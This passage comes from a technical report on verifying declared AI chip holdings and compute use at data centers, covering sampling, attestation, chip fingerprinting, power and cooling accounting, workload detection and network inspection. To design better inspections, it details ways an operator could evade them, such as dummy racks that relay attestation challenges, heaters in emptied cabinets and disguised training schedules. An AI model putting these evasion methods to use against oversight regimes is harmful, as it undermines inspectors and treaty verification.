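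An operator with several sites could take a few chips from each. Suppose it has ten sites like the example and takes 380 chips from each, or 3,800 in total. If inspectors check 80 chips at every site, the number they would check if all 3,800 were missing there, each visit has only a 26 percent chance of finding a gap, but the ten visits together have a 95 percent chance. The IAEA's manual proves this for material taken from different groups within one plant, and the same arithmetic works across sites if inspectors visit all of them before the operator can use the chips.

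### Walking the rest of the building

If the operator had every declared chip in place and 140 more racks behind a wall, inspectors would still read 300 correct serial numbers. They therefore also have to search the rest of the building for extra chips.

According to Baker, an operator might hide undeclared chips among the declared ones, in rooms that supposedly hold none, in secret rooms, or in whatever part of the site inspectors are not looking at. In the server halls, counting every rack and server should reveal extra ones. Inspectors can also pick some servers from the floor instead of the list, read their serial numbers and look them up in the registry. If an undeclared server sat in a declared position, its serial number would not match the registry.

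Inspectors need to see inside every room of about 50 square meters or more, which is enough space for fourteen racks and for people to work around them. They also need to open crates in the storerooms, where chips can sit without power. It makes sense to do this early in the visit, while colleagues watch the exits. A full rack weighs more than a ton and is hard to move unnoticed, but two people can wheel a single server away on a cart.

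Inspectors can look for secret rooms with a tape measure or a laser rangefinder. If the rooms along one side of the building add up to 90 meters and the outside wall is 100 meters long, they can ask to see the missing 10 meters. Satellite pictures can show whether anyone has extended the building since the baseline visit, but not whether anyone has added a wall inside it. Inspectors can also look for hidden racks by their power draw, which would be about 1.8 megawatts for fourteen racks.

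## Checking that a chip is what its label says

The count relies on serial numbers, which an operator can fake on labels and in its management software. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how someone can strip the number from one chip and attach it to another, or hand over a replica that carries the right number. US prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Supermicro case deceived inspectors with dummy servers and copied labels.

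If the operator of the example site moved 14 racks to an undeclared building, filled the gaps with older hardware and gave the replacements the declared numbers, every reading would match the declaration.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first, then confirming identity with a stronger test on a chip that is switched on. The table lists the possible tests, roughly in order of setup effort. The times are rough estimates for a practiced team.

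| Check | Time | What the maker has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the server run | About 10 minutes a server | Nothing |
| Timed benchmark | A few minutes a chip, plus starting the server | A sample chip, or an honest figure for its speed |
| Attestation | Seconds a chip | Keys, certificates and reference values |
| Manufacturing variation | Seconds a chip | Nothing for timing tests, special circuits for stronger ones |
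| X-ray | Perhaps half an hour a chip, after removing the cooling plate | A sample chip or drawings of the package |
| Laboratory examination | Weeks, and it destroys the chip | The circuit design |

### Switching it on and timing it

Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test that equipment works and to check its labels for tampering. This rules out an empty case or a nonworking replica, but a fake with a few cheap processors inside could still light its indicator lamps and warm the coolant.

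A timed benchmark is harder to fake. Inspectors load a program that multiplies large tables of numbers, which it generates from a random number they choose on the spot so that nobody can prepare the results in advance. If the job takes 2.5 × 10¹⁷ sixteen-bit operations, an accelerator at the example site needs 100 seconds at peak speed and perhaps two minutes in practice. An H100 needs more than four minutes even at its peak. Inspectors should use their own stopwatch, because the operator controls the server's clock. They can check the result on a laptop, because multiplying both sides of the equation by a random column of numbers takes far fewer steps than repeating the calculation.

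The operator could still pass the job to a genuine accelerator elsewhere, so the server has to run alone. A liquid-cooled server can't run on a table, and in its own rack it stays connected to 17 others. The site would need test racks with power and coolant but no network. Inspectors open servers in ten batches of about 30, and two test racks hold 36 servers, enough for one batch at a time. If moving, starting and testing a batch took an hour, the tests would add about ten hours to the visit.

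Both sides would read the benchmark's source code beforehand, since the operator will not want unknown code on its machines. The inspectors worry that the operator's software may alter the benchmark as it loads. *SAGE* (2022) tried to show an outsider that code runs unmodified on a GPU with no special security hardware. It still needed a trusted checker nearby, which ran in a protected area of the server's Intel processor, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025).

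Another test measures the pattern of delays inside the chip rather than its speed. A GPU contains many small processors that share its memory, and how long each takes to fetch data depends on where the data sits. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured these delays on rented GPUs without any key from the maker. Nvidia's B200 consists of two pieces of silicon joined together, and its 148 processors fell into two groups of 74. A fetch across the join took 30 clock cycles longer, about 15 billionths of a second. The much older V100 showed no such groups. One snapshot of a whole chip took about 2.5 seconds.

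The pattern separates some chips more clearly than others. The H200, from the generation before the B200, also split into two groups, of 66 processors each, with a delay of 31 cycles. If an operator could switch off 16 of a B200's processors for the visit, the two chips would look much more alike.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation is a chip's signed electronic response that states its identity and condition. It depends on digital signatures. The chip signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the secret. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organization. Gu and colleagues studied the procedure on Nvidia's H100, and it runs roughly as follows:

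1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different secret key into each chip. Only a security processor inside the chip can read it.
2. When the chip starts, it checks its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. It then combines the secret key with measurements of that firmware to make a new pair of keys for signing reports.
3. The inspector sends the chip a random number, so that a recording of an earlier response is useless.
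4. The chip returns a signed report with the random number and 64 measurements. Each measurement is a digital fingerprint of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a setting.
5. The inspector checks the signature through a chain of five certificates. The first covers the key that signed the report and the next covers the chip's permanent key. The chain ends at Nvidia's root certificate, of which the inspector uses a separate copy in case the operator's software supplies a false one.
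6. The inspector asks Nvidia's online service whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's list of approved values.

*EnclaveX* (2026) gives the same outline, including the random number in the signed report. If all the steps succeed, a particular genuine chip has just responded. The declaration should list each chip's public key beside its serial number so that inspectors can tell whether the right chip responded.

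Newer systems extend the procedure beyond a single chip. Gu and colleagues could not test several GPUs together on their H100 server, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup that also encrypts the links between GPUs. According to Nvidia's documentation, other parts of a server, such as the controller that manages it remotely, have their own identity keys.

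Companies already use attestation to account for chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects signed evidence from GPUs in customers' data centers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the software mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the records in its audits. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as the example site holds.

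### A genuine response from the wrong building

A valid signature doesn't show where the chip is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes an attack in which someone presents a genuine report from one machine as the report of another. The proposed remedy is for the organization that runs the machines to endorse them, which assumes that the organization keeps its own hardware secure. That assumption makes sense for a cloud company worried about outside attackers, but in an inspection the organization itself is under suspicion. *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for attesting facts about large AI models, excludes physically swapped GPUs from its scope.

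At the example site, the 14 missing racks could sit in the undeclared building, connected to the dummy racks by optical fiber. When an inspector sent a random number to a dummy, it would forward the number and return the genuine chip's response, so all 1,008 missing accelerators would pass. Measuring the signal's delay could expose a distant chip, but one across town would be harder to detect.

Inspectors in the building, unlike a remote verifier, can disconnect the machine. A sampled server in a test rack with no network can't forward a challenge to another machine. For a full check, the operator could unplug the outside links of one hall for a few minutes while its 25,200 accelerators respond. The responses could then come only from inside the hall, unless the operator had hidden a cable or a radio. During the check, customers would lose service and any training job that spans several halls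 would stop.

Requiring every accelerator in a disconnected hall to respond with its own key would help most under a strict agreement, where inspectors would otherwise have to open most of the servers to find two missing ones. With this check, two missing servers would show up as eight missing responses.

### Weaknesses in the chips' security

Like remote proof of location, attestation fails if someone extracts the secret key. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's protection doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the connections inside. They consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A state that owns 100,000 accelerators could sacrifice some while learning how to extract keys. However, each chip has its own key, so hiding 1,008 missing accelerators would take 1,008 successful extractions, unless the operator found a flaw that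 exposed the key on every chip.

Researchers have published several such flaws in related products. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that protected processors often contain implementation mistakes because they are so complex, and cites one that let an attacker forge attestations with software alone. Other researchers, with physical access and inexpensive equipment, extracted signing keys from fully updated server processors and could then pass Nvidia's check while GPU work ran outside the protected environment. Because those keys came from the server's main processor, not the accelerator, inspectors should check the accelerator's signature on their own computer and ignore what the main processor reports about it.

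*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that there is a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access. Ansari argues for hardware that reveals tampering, which is closer to the standard of nuclear inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. Age is also a problem because some chips have their signature method built into the circuits, so the owner has to replace the chip if cryptographers abandon the method. Since accelerators may stay in use for many years, a registry would probably contain some whose signatures no longer prove anything.

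### Whether rivals can trust the maker

Attestation means trusting the chip's maker instead of the operator. Nvidia runs three separate services to check the evidence, publish the reference values and report revoked certificates. According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence sends its evidence to the service that checks it. Intel's verification service also forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia and returns the result.

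Suppose Chinese inspectors visit the example site and it is in the United States. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that nothing in the design prevents a chip maker and a spy agency from producing valid attestations together. The US government could ask Nvidia for a thousand extra identities and load them into dummy hardware in place of the missing chips, and the inspectors would find every signature valid. American inspectors at a site in China full of Nvidia chips would have less to fear, since a company under American law issued the keys. But the Chinese operator would have reason to object, because Nvidia could revoke the certificates of genuine chips and make an honest site look fraudulent. If a Chinese company made the chips, these concerns would be reversed.

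Inspectors could rely less on the maker by recording every chip's public key at the baseline visit, after testing a sample of the chips by other means. On later visits they would check only whether chips with the same keys respond. This would stop a maker from inventing new identities for old chips, but a maker that had kept copies of the secret keys could still put them into dummy chips.

Baker and colleagues also suggest that the two sides could create the reference values together, by running a correct startup on a protected computer that both accept, so that neither relies on the maker's list. They also suggest a way to revoke keys, so that a stolen key would not become a permanent weakness. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the security module is a working part of the chip and not a decoy. That requires examining the circuits in a laboratory, and without one, inspectors would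 still have to place some trust in the maker.

### Identity from manufacturing variation

Manufacturing leaves tiny differences in the silicon of every chip, which change how fast a circuit switches or which value a memory cell takes when the power comes on. A physically unclonable function is a circuit that turns these differences into an identifying response. Nobody, including the maker, chooses the response, so there is no factory record of it to steal. Inspectors would record each chip's response at the baseline visit and compare it with the response at the next one.

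Ansari lists the technique as a possible basis for a chip registry but notes that its security and feasibility need more research. The timing test by Alpay and Alpay does something similar on existing chips. They ran a consumer GPU at full load for six hours, and its pattern of delays stayed almost constant, with a typical variation of 0.09 clock cycles. The method also told two GPUs apart without error, but these were different products. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that two chips of the same model differ enough to be told apart. Inspectors would need to distinguish such chips, because nearly all the example site's accelerators are the same model.

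Six hours is also much shorter than the months between inspections, during which chips age and technicians change the firmware. If even one chip in a thousand no longer matched its earlier pattern, a full check of the example site would produce about 100 false alarms.

A dummy could also play back a recording of the genuine chip's pattern. Inspectors could make this harder by measuring randomly chosen delays and running the test on a server with no network. Alpay and Alpay see the fingerprint as a complement to location checks, since a chip elsewhere that responded in place of the declared one would have a different pattern. They don't claim the fingerprint is tamper-proof, and the operator can cut the power or refuse to run the program.

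### X-rays and the laboratory

An X-ray of the package could show how many large pieces of silicon and how many stacks of memory it contains. That would be enough to expose an empty package or to tell a B200 from a chip with only one large piece of silicon, but it would not show what the circuits do. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), a proposal for checking nuclear weapons, avoids digital chips in its measuring device, arguing that no current technique can rule out hidden circuits among millions of transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The device instead uses about 500 separate parts, each around a centimeter in size, which inspectors can X-ray, take apart or test one by one.

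Some researchers look for hidden circuits without damaging the chip. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) uses machine learning to search images of a chip's magnetic field for anomalies. This method could screen more chips than a laboratory can take apart, though inspectors would still need to know what a clean chip looks like.

In a laboratory, technicians can remove a chip's layers one by one and photograph each with an electron microscope. Chip companies already do this to study failures and settle patent disputes. The images show what the factory built, including any circuits that the specifications leave out. Inspectors need the maker's design to compare with the images, and they also have to check the design itself for hidden functions, which is a separate and harder job.

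A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and Baker and colleagues consider ways to photograph them faster. A laboratory could take 100 copies of the same chip, grind each down to a different layer, and photograph all the layers at once. That would use up about 0.1 percent of the example site's accelerators. Alternatively, the laboratory could examine only the security module. Ansari cites an auditing framework that reserves destructive tests for its highest level of assurance, which the framework describes as not yet feasible.

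Laboratory work is slow, so it makes sense to do it once for each type of chip and use faster tests to check that the chips on site match the one examined there. The operator must not choose the specimen. Avellar and Grunewald propose a procedure for export checks that would also suit these inspections. Officials name random serial numbers, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A treaty body could instead send its specimens to a laboratory that both sides supervise. Random selection could still miss a hidden circuit if the maker put it into only part of a batch.

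### Chips that are better than declared

An operator that wants to hide computing capacity would instead declare a better chip as a worse one. Suppose it declared the example site's 100,800 accelerators as H100s. Inspectors would calculate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes the site about five weeks, when it really takes two. The declaration would leave out about 60 percent of the site's computing power.

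Inspectors can't use a benchmark to detect a faster chip labeled as an H100, because the operator could lower its clock speed during the test. The result shows only that the chip is at least that fast. Attestation would reveal the chip's true type if the maker is honest. Otherwise, inspectors could lift the cooling plate from a few sampled accelerators and compare the packages with a genuine H100, using X-rays if the outside matches.

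Disabled functions are harder to judge. Makers sometimes turn off part of a chip permanently by blowing tiny fuses inside it, but they can also turn it off with firmware, which an update can reverse. Ansari mentions an Intel product that lets customers unlock processor features after purchase, and a proposal under which a GPU without a valid license would fall to 1 percent of its performance. An inspector who tested such a GPU after its license lapsed would measure only 1 percent of its full speed.

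An attestation report includes measurements of the firmware, but only as it is when the report is made, so the operator could load the slow version before the visit and the fast one afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that would record any time the chip ran without the approved firmware. For existing accelerators, a counting rule would be simpler. The agreement could rate every chip at the full speed of its silicon unless a laboratory had confirmed that the missing functions cannot be restored.

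### New accelerators without a reference sample

Inspectors can get reference samples of a chip on open sale by buying a few anonymously from several sellers, so that the maker can't prepare special ones. But a company that designs accelerators for its own data centers may never sell any, so the only samples come from the party under inspection, which could supply slower ones. These chips may also lack attestation, or have attestation whose certificates the other side doesn't accept.

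One approach to verifying nuclear warheads compares each item with a "golden copy" that the parties agree is genuine, and they must negotiate how to establish that copy. Chip inspectors face a similar problem, and could draw their reference samples at random from the racks. Comparing several hundred samples would show whether the site's chips are all alike, but not whether the operator had slowed them all down in the same way.

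Baker and colleagues describe two ways to check a new chip's speed without trusting its designer. Inspectors can estimate the speed by comparing the chip with known devices. For a precise figure, a laboratory scans the chip's layers, counts how many operations its circuits can do in each clock cycle, and multiplies that by the clock speed, which inspectors can measure from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

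Until the laboratory finishes examining an unknown accelerator, an agreement could rate it as equal to the fastest known chip that draws the same power. This would probably overstate the capacity of most new designs, which would give the operator a reason to hand over samples and drawings early.

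## Power and cooling as a cross-check

A chip count includes only the racks that inspectors find, but every running accelerator uses electricity, even one hidden behind a false wall. In power accounting, inspectors estimate how much power the declared equipment should draw, measure how much the site draws, and ask the operator to explain any difference.

The racks at the example site draw 182 megawatts (MW) at full load. If meters showed 220 MW going into the racks, the declaration would be leaving out about 290 racks. A reading below 182 MW is harder to interpret because chips often sit idle. An operator could also hide the removal of 14 racks by running electric heaters in the empty cabinets to draw the 1.8 MW those racks had used. Power accounting is therefore more useful for finding extra chips than for finding missing ones.

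### Predicting the draw

A manufacturer's power rating is a poor basis for the prediction. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests on H100 servers that peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, 18 percent below their 10.2-kilowatt rating. If inspectors relied on ratings at the example site and the equipment there also peaked 18 percent below them, the operator would have room for about 33 MW of undeclared equipment, or some 250 racks.

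Metering a few randomly chosen racks while they run a demanding job would be better, but the operator can limit each chip's power. Engineers at one large cluster limited each GPU to 1,020 watts to fit the racks' power budget, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026). An operator could raise the limit for the inspectors' test and lower it afterwards. If the declared racks then drew 10 percent less than in the test, the operator could add 140 racks drawing 18 MW without exceeding the power use predicted from the test.

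The estimate is less accurate when a site has several generations of chips. A megawatt runs roughly 950 H100s or 550 of the example site's newer accelerators. If the operator declared 50 MW of H100s but installed the newer chips, the meter reading would be the same, but the site could do almost one and a half times as many operations. Ordinary servers add more uncertainty. If the example site also had 10 MW of them, and their power use varied between 5 and 10 MW, the difference could hide 38 racks of accelerators. The operator could avoid this problem by putting ordinary servers in a hall with its own meter.

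### Where to put the meter

A meter at the grid connection measures the cooling plant and everything else on the site along with the computing equipment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, puts total power at 20 to 50 percent above the power of the computing equipment, which for the example site means 218 to 273 MW. An undeclared fifth of the site (280 racks) would draw only 36 MW, less than the 55 MW width of that range, so inspectors who had only the grid meter and a rule of thumb for cooling could miss it.

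Meters closer to the racks avoid most of this uncertainty. The table assumes that cooling and other equipment add 30 percent and that each meter has an error of 0.5 percent.

| Where the meter is | What it measures at the example site | What its error could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | The whole site, about 237 MW | 1.2 MW, or 9 racks |
| Cable to one hall | 350 racks, 45.5 MW | 0.23 MW, or almost 2 racks |
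| Cable to one rack | 72 accelerators, 130 kW | 0.65 kW, or a third of one accelerator's share |

Baker and colleagues expect that a few standard meters could cover a whole data center, but that precise readings for each chip might require redesigning servers to put a sensor between each chip and its power supply. Hall and rack meters are a reasonable compromise.

Some power turns into heat in transformers, batteries and power supplies on the way to the chips. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes that 90 percent reaches the chips. Small errors in this figure matter. If the example site's chips used 164 MW, the supply would have to provide 182 MW at 90 percent efficiency but only 180 MW at 91 percent, and the 2 MW difference is enough to run 15 racks.

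Inspectors also have to account for power that bypasses the meter, such as the hidden cables and backup generators that Baker and colleagues mention. Running 140 undeclared racks on diesel would take about 110,000 liters a day, or three to four tanker trucks, which would be hard to explain as generator tests. A gas pipeline would be less conspicuous, so inspectors would want to meter the gas too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that generating power off the grid is a fairly simple way to hide a load, and that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generators may make off-grid power normal. Batteries could run hidden racks during a visit, but supplying 14 racks for one day takes about 44 megawatt-hours, and the operator has to recharge the batteries afterward.

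### Following the heat

Since the racks' power ends up as heat, inspectors can also measure the cooling water. The heat it carries away each second equals its flow, times its heat capacity, times the rise in its temperature:

heat = flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

Warming one kilogram of water by 1 °C takes about 4,190 joules. If the water at the example site warms by 10 °C, removing 182 MW of heat takes about 4,300 kilograms of water a second, or roughly 3 kilograms a second for each rack.

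Measuring the heat carried away by the coolant is usually less precise than measuring electrical power. With a heat load of 180 MW and a temperature rise of 10 °C, an error of 0.1 °C in the rise changes the result by 1 percent, or 1.8 MW. Antifreeze lowers the coolant's heat capacity, so inspectors would need to test a sample. Fans also remove some of the heat, which inspectors would have to estimate separately.

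Cooling measurements can also reveal power from a hidden cable or an unmetered generator, because that power turns into heat. Fourteen undeclared racks would need about 43 kilograms of cooling water a second, enough to fill a pipe 15 centimeters wide at a brisk flow. The operator could build a separate cooling system for them, but inspectors could find its pipes and chillers by walking around the building and looking at the roof.

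### How much extra load would show

Meter error and a small change in the cooling load could hide 14 extra racks, or 1 percent of the site, in power readings at the grid connection. Changes in how busy the chips are could hide far more. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. The difference between 60 and 80 percent is 36 MW for the example site's racks, as much as an undeclared fifth of them would draw.

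Undeclared racks equal to a fifth of the declared ones would be obvious only if everything ran at full load, when the racks would draw 218 MW instead of 182. If the declared racks ran at 70 percent of capacity and the undeclared ones at full load, the total would be about 164 MW, and the operator could say that the declared racks had been busier than usual.

Inspectors can avoid this problem by metering every declared rack and the cables that supply the halls at the same time, then comparing the sum of the rack readings with the cable reading. Both rise and fall with the workload, so the difference should contain only losses, meter errors and the power drawn by undeclared equipment. The example site would need 1,400 rack meters, too many to install during a short visit, so the method makes sense mainly with meters that stay in place between visits.

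### From energy to operations

Even a perfect meter measures energy rather than computing, and the energy an operation takes depends on the format of the numbers, their values (multiplying zeros flips fewer transistors) and where the chip has stored them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on an Nvidia A100 ranging from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a difference of about 25 times.

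An operator could use this variation to hide work. It would run the declared job on data that takes little energy and spend the energy saved on a hidden job. The meter would show a total that is plausible for the declared job alone. Kimpson and colleagues derive the limit:

hidden operations ≤ (D × (r_high − r_low) + E) / r_hidden

Here D is the number of declared operations, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that one of them could take. E is the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses for everything else, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could take. In their measurements, a declared sixteen-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and a hidden eight-bit one could take as little as 0.51. The difference of 1.09 picojoules per declared operation could therefore be enough for two hidden ones.

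The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared job leaves free on the chip. In the worst case, the declared job uses 42 percent of the chip's capacity, and hidden work could equal another 116 percent. The total can exceed 100 percent because the A100 does eight-bit operations at twice its sixteen-bit speed. The 116 percent is an upper limit, but Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of jobs that used the same energy, and in one pair the cheating job hid work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity.

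The limit on hidden work would fall from 116 to 34 percent if inspectors reran the declared work to measure its energy and also knew the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet establish. If they could also assume that the hidden work resembled the AI calculations the researchers measured, and that the chip was never cold, the limit would fall to 5.9 percent. If the same percentage applied to the example site, it would still allow about 4.7 × 10²⁶ hidden operations a year, enough for four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

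### The shape of the power curve

Inspectors can learn more about the kind of work from how power use changes over time. In most large training runs, the chips alternate between computing together and exchanging results, often about once a second, and their power use falls during each exchange. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 2024, the power draw swung by tens of megawatts. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* calculates a swing of 66.7 MW for 100,000 H100s, and *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may drop 80 to 95 percent of their load in a fraction of a second.

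These swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid, so honest operators have good reasons to remove them. *EasyRider* proposes hardware that smooths the load. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization* describes a cluster where a small extra program on the GPUs used power during the pauses, which removed the training pulses from the cluster's power curve. A smooth curve is therefore not evidence that a site isn't training.

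Several experiments in 2026, mostly on single chips, tested whether power readings can identify workloads despite the doubts of Scher and Thiergart.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect AI training using the sensors inside GPUs, which report power, temperature and memory use once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and built a program that recognized training with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then disguised training in 20 ways, such as by mixing it with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. When they tested the program on disguises that were not in its training data, its accuracy on the hardest ones fell to between 43 and 87 percent. An operator who controls the software could also replay old readings, so inspectors could rely on this method only if the chips protected their sensor data.

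An external probe avoids that weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 chip, a newer version of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

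The researchers also made 680 recordings of disguised training. For three of the four disguises, their program caught at least 99 percent of the recordings, even when it had not seen that disguise before. It caught only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth, which updates a small set of added weights and runs inference most of the time. An extra rule that looked for the dip raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

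Both programs learned from examples of training, so they may miss training disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, taught a program only what the declared work looks like and had it flag everything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden in inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson did not test whether an operator could evade the program by adapting the disguise to it, and the only AI model tested was far smaller than leading models.

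The program also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 that set the alarm level, the program completely missed one kind of hidden training, without any sign of a problem. Inspectors could check the program by running some training themselves, but it would have to resemble the disguised kind, because ordinary training still set off the alarm. Recording during a single visit may not be enough, because with a reference taken from about four minutes of work, the program flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

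### Reading the pattern from outside the halls

Putting a probe on every chip at the example site would take 100,800 probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter for a whole site could be enough. It simulates the power curves using a model of AI training from Ko and Zhu's study of the power grid, *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025).

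The program divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second slices and finds the strongest rhythms in each. It then looks for a rhythm that continues from slice to slice, even if its speed drifts. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of the five-minute periods without a large run. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

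Only one of eight ways to disguise the training schedule worked well. It varies the amount of work between weight updates so much that there is no steady rhythm. The best version hid 73 percent of five-minute periods, but in a small test the operator needed 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model. The program still detected 87 percent of such runs over a full day.

These results come from simulated sites, and the inference part of the simulation has not been compared with real measurements. The program also detects a rhythm in power use that loads other than training can share. In one test, it mistook simulated loads such as an inference service with regular bursts of requests for training at least 97 percent of the time. Energy storage could hide the rhythm by flattening the power curve, though a meter between the storage and the chips would still record it.

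### Old meter readings

An operator can pause its training for a visit, but earlier power records are harder to change, especially if the utility company has its own copy. These records usually contain monthly totals or averages over 15 minutes or an hour, which are far too coarse to show power use that rises and falls every second. They can still show when the load changed. If the operator says that a hall opened in June and the utility's records show a lasting rise of 45 MW in March, inspectors can ask what was running there.

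Hourly records may also help distinguish training from inference. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training keeps thousands of accelerators near their rated power for days or months, while demand for inference varies irregularly. If the example site had declared only inference, two weeks of steady draw near 182 MW would be suspicious, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the site that long. A run on 140 racks would be much harder to notice, because it would add about 13.5 gigawatt-hours a month, half the difference between operating the site at 60 percent of capacity and at 80 percent.

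Water bills can help check the electricity records at sites that cool by evaporation. Removing 182 MW of heat this way would take roughly 6,400 tons of water a day. All these records are less reliable if the state controls the utilities and has time to alter the records. An agreement could require utilities to send copies to the inspecting body every month, so that a government would have to falsify them before knowing what inspectors would ask.

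Regional records might also help inspectors look for undeclared buildings. The 140 racks missing from the example site would draw about 18 MW if they were running elsewhere. However, *How to Catch a GPU* notes that even a constant 10 MW load is not enough to identify a building as an AI data center, and cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size. The records could give inspectors a list of buildings to ask about, but the list might omit a building with its own generators.

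## What the network shows about training capacity

Power readings show how hard the racks at a site are working, but not which racks are working on the same job. Since the accelerators in a large training run have to keep exchanging results, the cables between racks determine which racks can train together. Inspectors can examine the cables without accessing the weights, data or code.

### Why training needs fast links

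A large model does not fit in one chip's memory. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes training a model with 535 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Each parameter took up 16 bytes, because the chips also stored the latest adjustments and a running record of earlier ones, for a total of about 8.6 terabytes (TB). One Nvidia B200 has about 0.2 TB of usable memory, so storing this data took at least 44 chips, not counting the memory needed for the calculations themselves.

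The scale-up network mainly carries the intermediate results that chips sharing one copy of a model constantly exchange. According to NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*, the links inside one 72-GPU rack carry 130 TB a second in total, or about 1.8 TB for each GPU.

Forty-four of the example site's accelerators would take about 86 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers therefore train many copies of the model at once, each on its own group of chips and on different data. After every batch, the groups average their adjustments to keep the copies identical. Scher and Thiergart calculate the resulting traffic for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained mostly in groups of 128 H100s. A batch took about 6.2 seconds, and the adjustments came to about 810 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes per parameter, so each group had to send and receive about 131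 GB a second.

The scale-out network carries this exchange. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta gives each GPU 800 gigabits a second (Gb/s), which is 100 GB a second at eight bits to a byte. A rack at the example site with the same links could send 7.2 TB a second to the rest of the hall, about 55 times what a Llama group needed on average. The extra speed is useful because chips may sit idle until an exchange finishes.

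### What inspectors can read from the cables

Inspectors can compare the declared network diagram with the equipment in the halls. Suppose each first-level switch has 64 ports. If 32 connect to accelerators and 32 to higher-level switches, the accelerators can exchange data with the rest of the hall at full speed. If only four connect to higher-level switches, the accelerators get at most an eighth of that speed.

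Inspectors can also use port counts to check the number of chips. At 32 accelerators per switch, a hall of 25,200 accelerators needs about 790 first-level switches. If inspectors found 1,000, they would ask what the other 210 connect to.

Inspectors can also read the labels on the plugs of the optical cables. Each plug contains a small transceiver that converts electrical signals to light, and the label gives its speed and range. A transceiver with a range of 500 meters suits a server hall, but one with a range of 80 kilometers suggests a link to another town. Inspectors can check where cables lead while they count chips. When a technician shuts down a server, the lights should go out on the switch ports that the diagram shows it connected to.

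Random checks would catch a diagram that is wrong in many places, but would probably miss a single hidden cable. One cable can be enough to carry a training run's traffic, since an 800 Gb/s link takes 20 seconds to carry the 2 TB of adjustments that a trillion-parameter model has to exchange. Inspectors should look for such a cable by examining every opening where cables pass through a hall's walls, since there are far fewer openings than cables.

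They also can't assume that each rack is a separate group. Lee and colleagues describe a version of Nvidia's design in which two racks of 36 GPUs form one group of 72. A training cluster can also span several buildings. Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, joined by miles of fiber so that they work as one machine. Techstrong.it reports that Meta had earlier combined 129,000 H100s in five data centers on one campus. The same networking method can join GPUs in different regions, according to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026). *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are also working on networks that span regions. An agreement would have to treat linked buildings as one site, or an operator could divide a large cluster among several small declarations.

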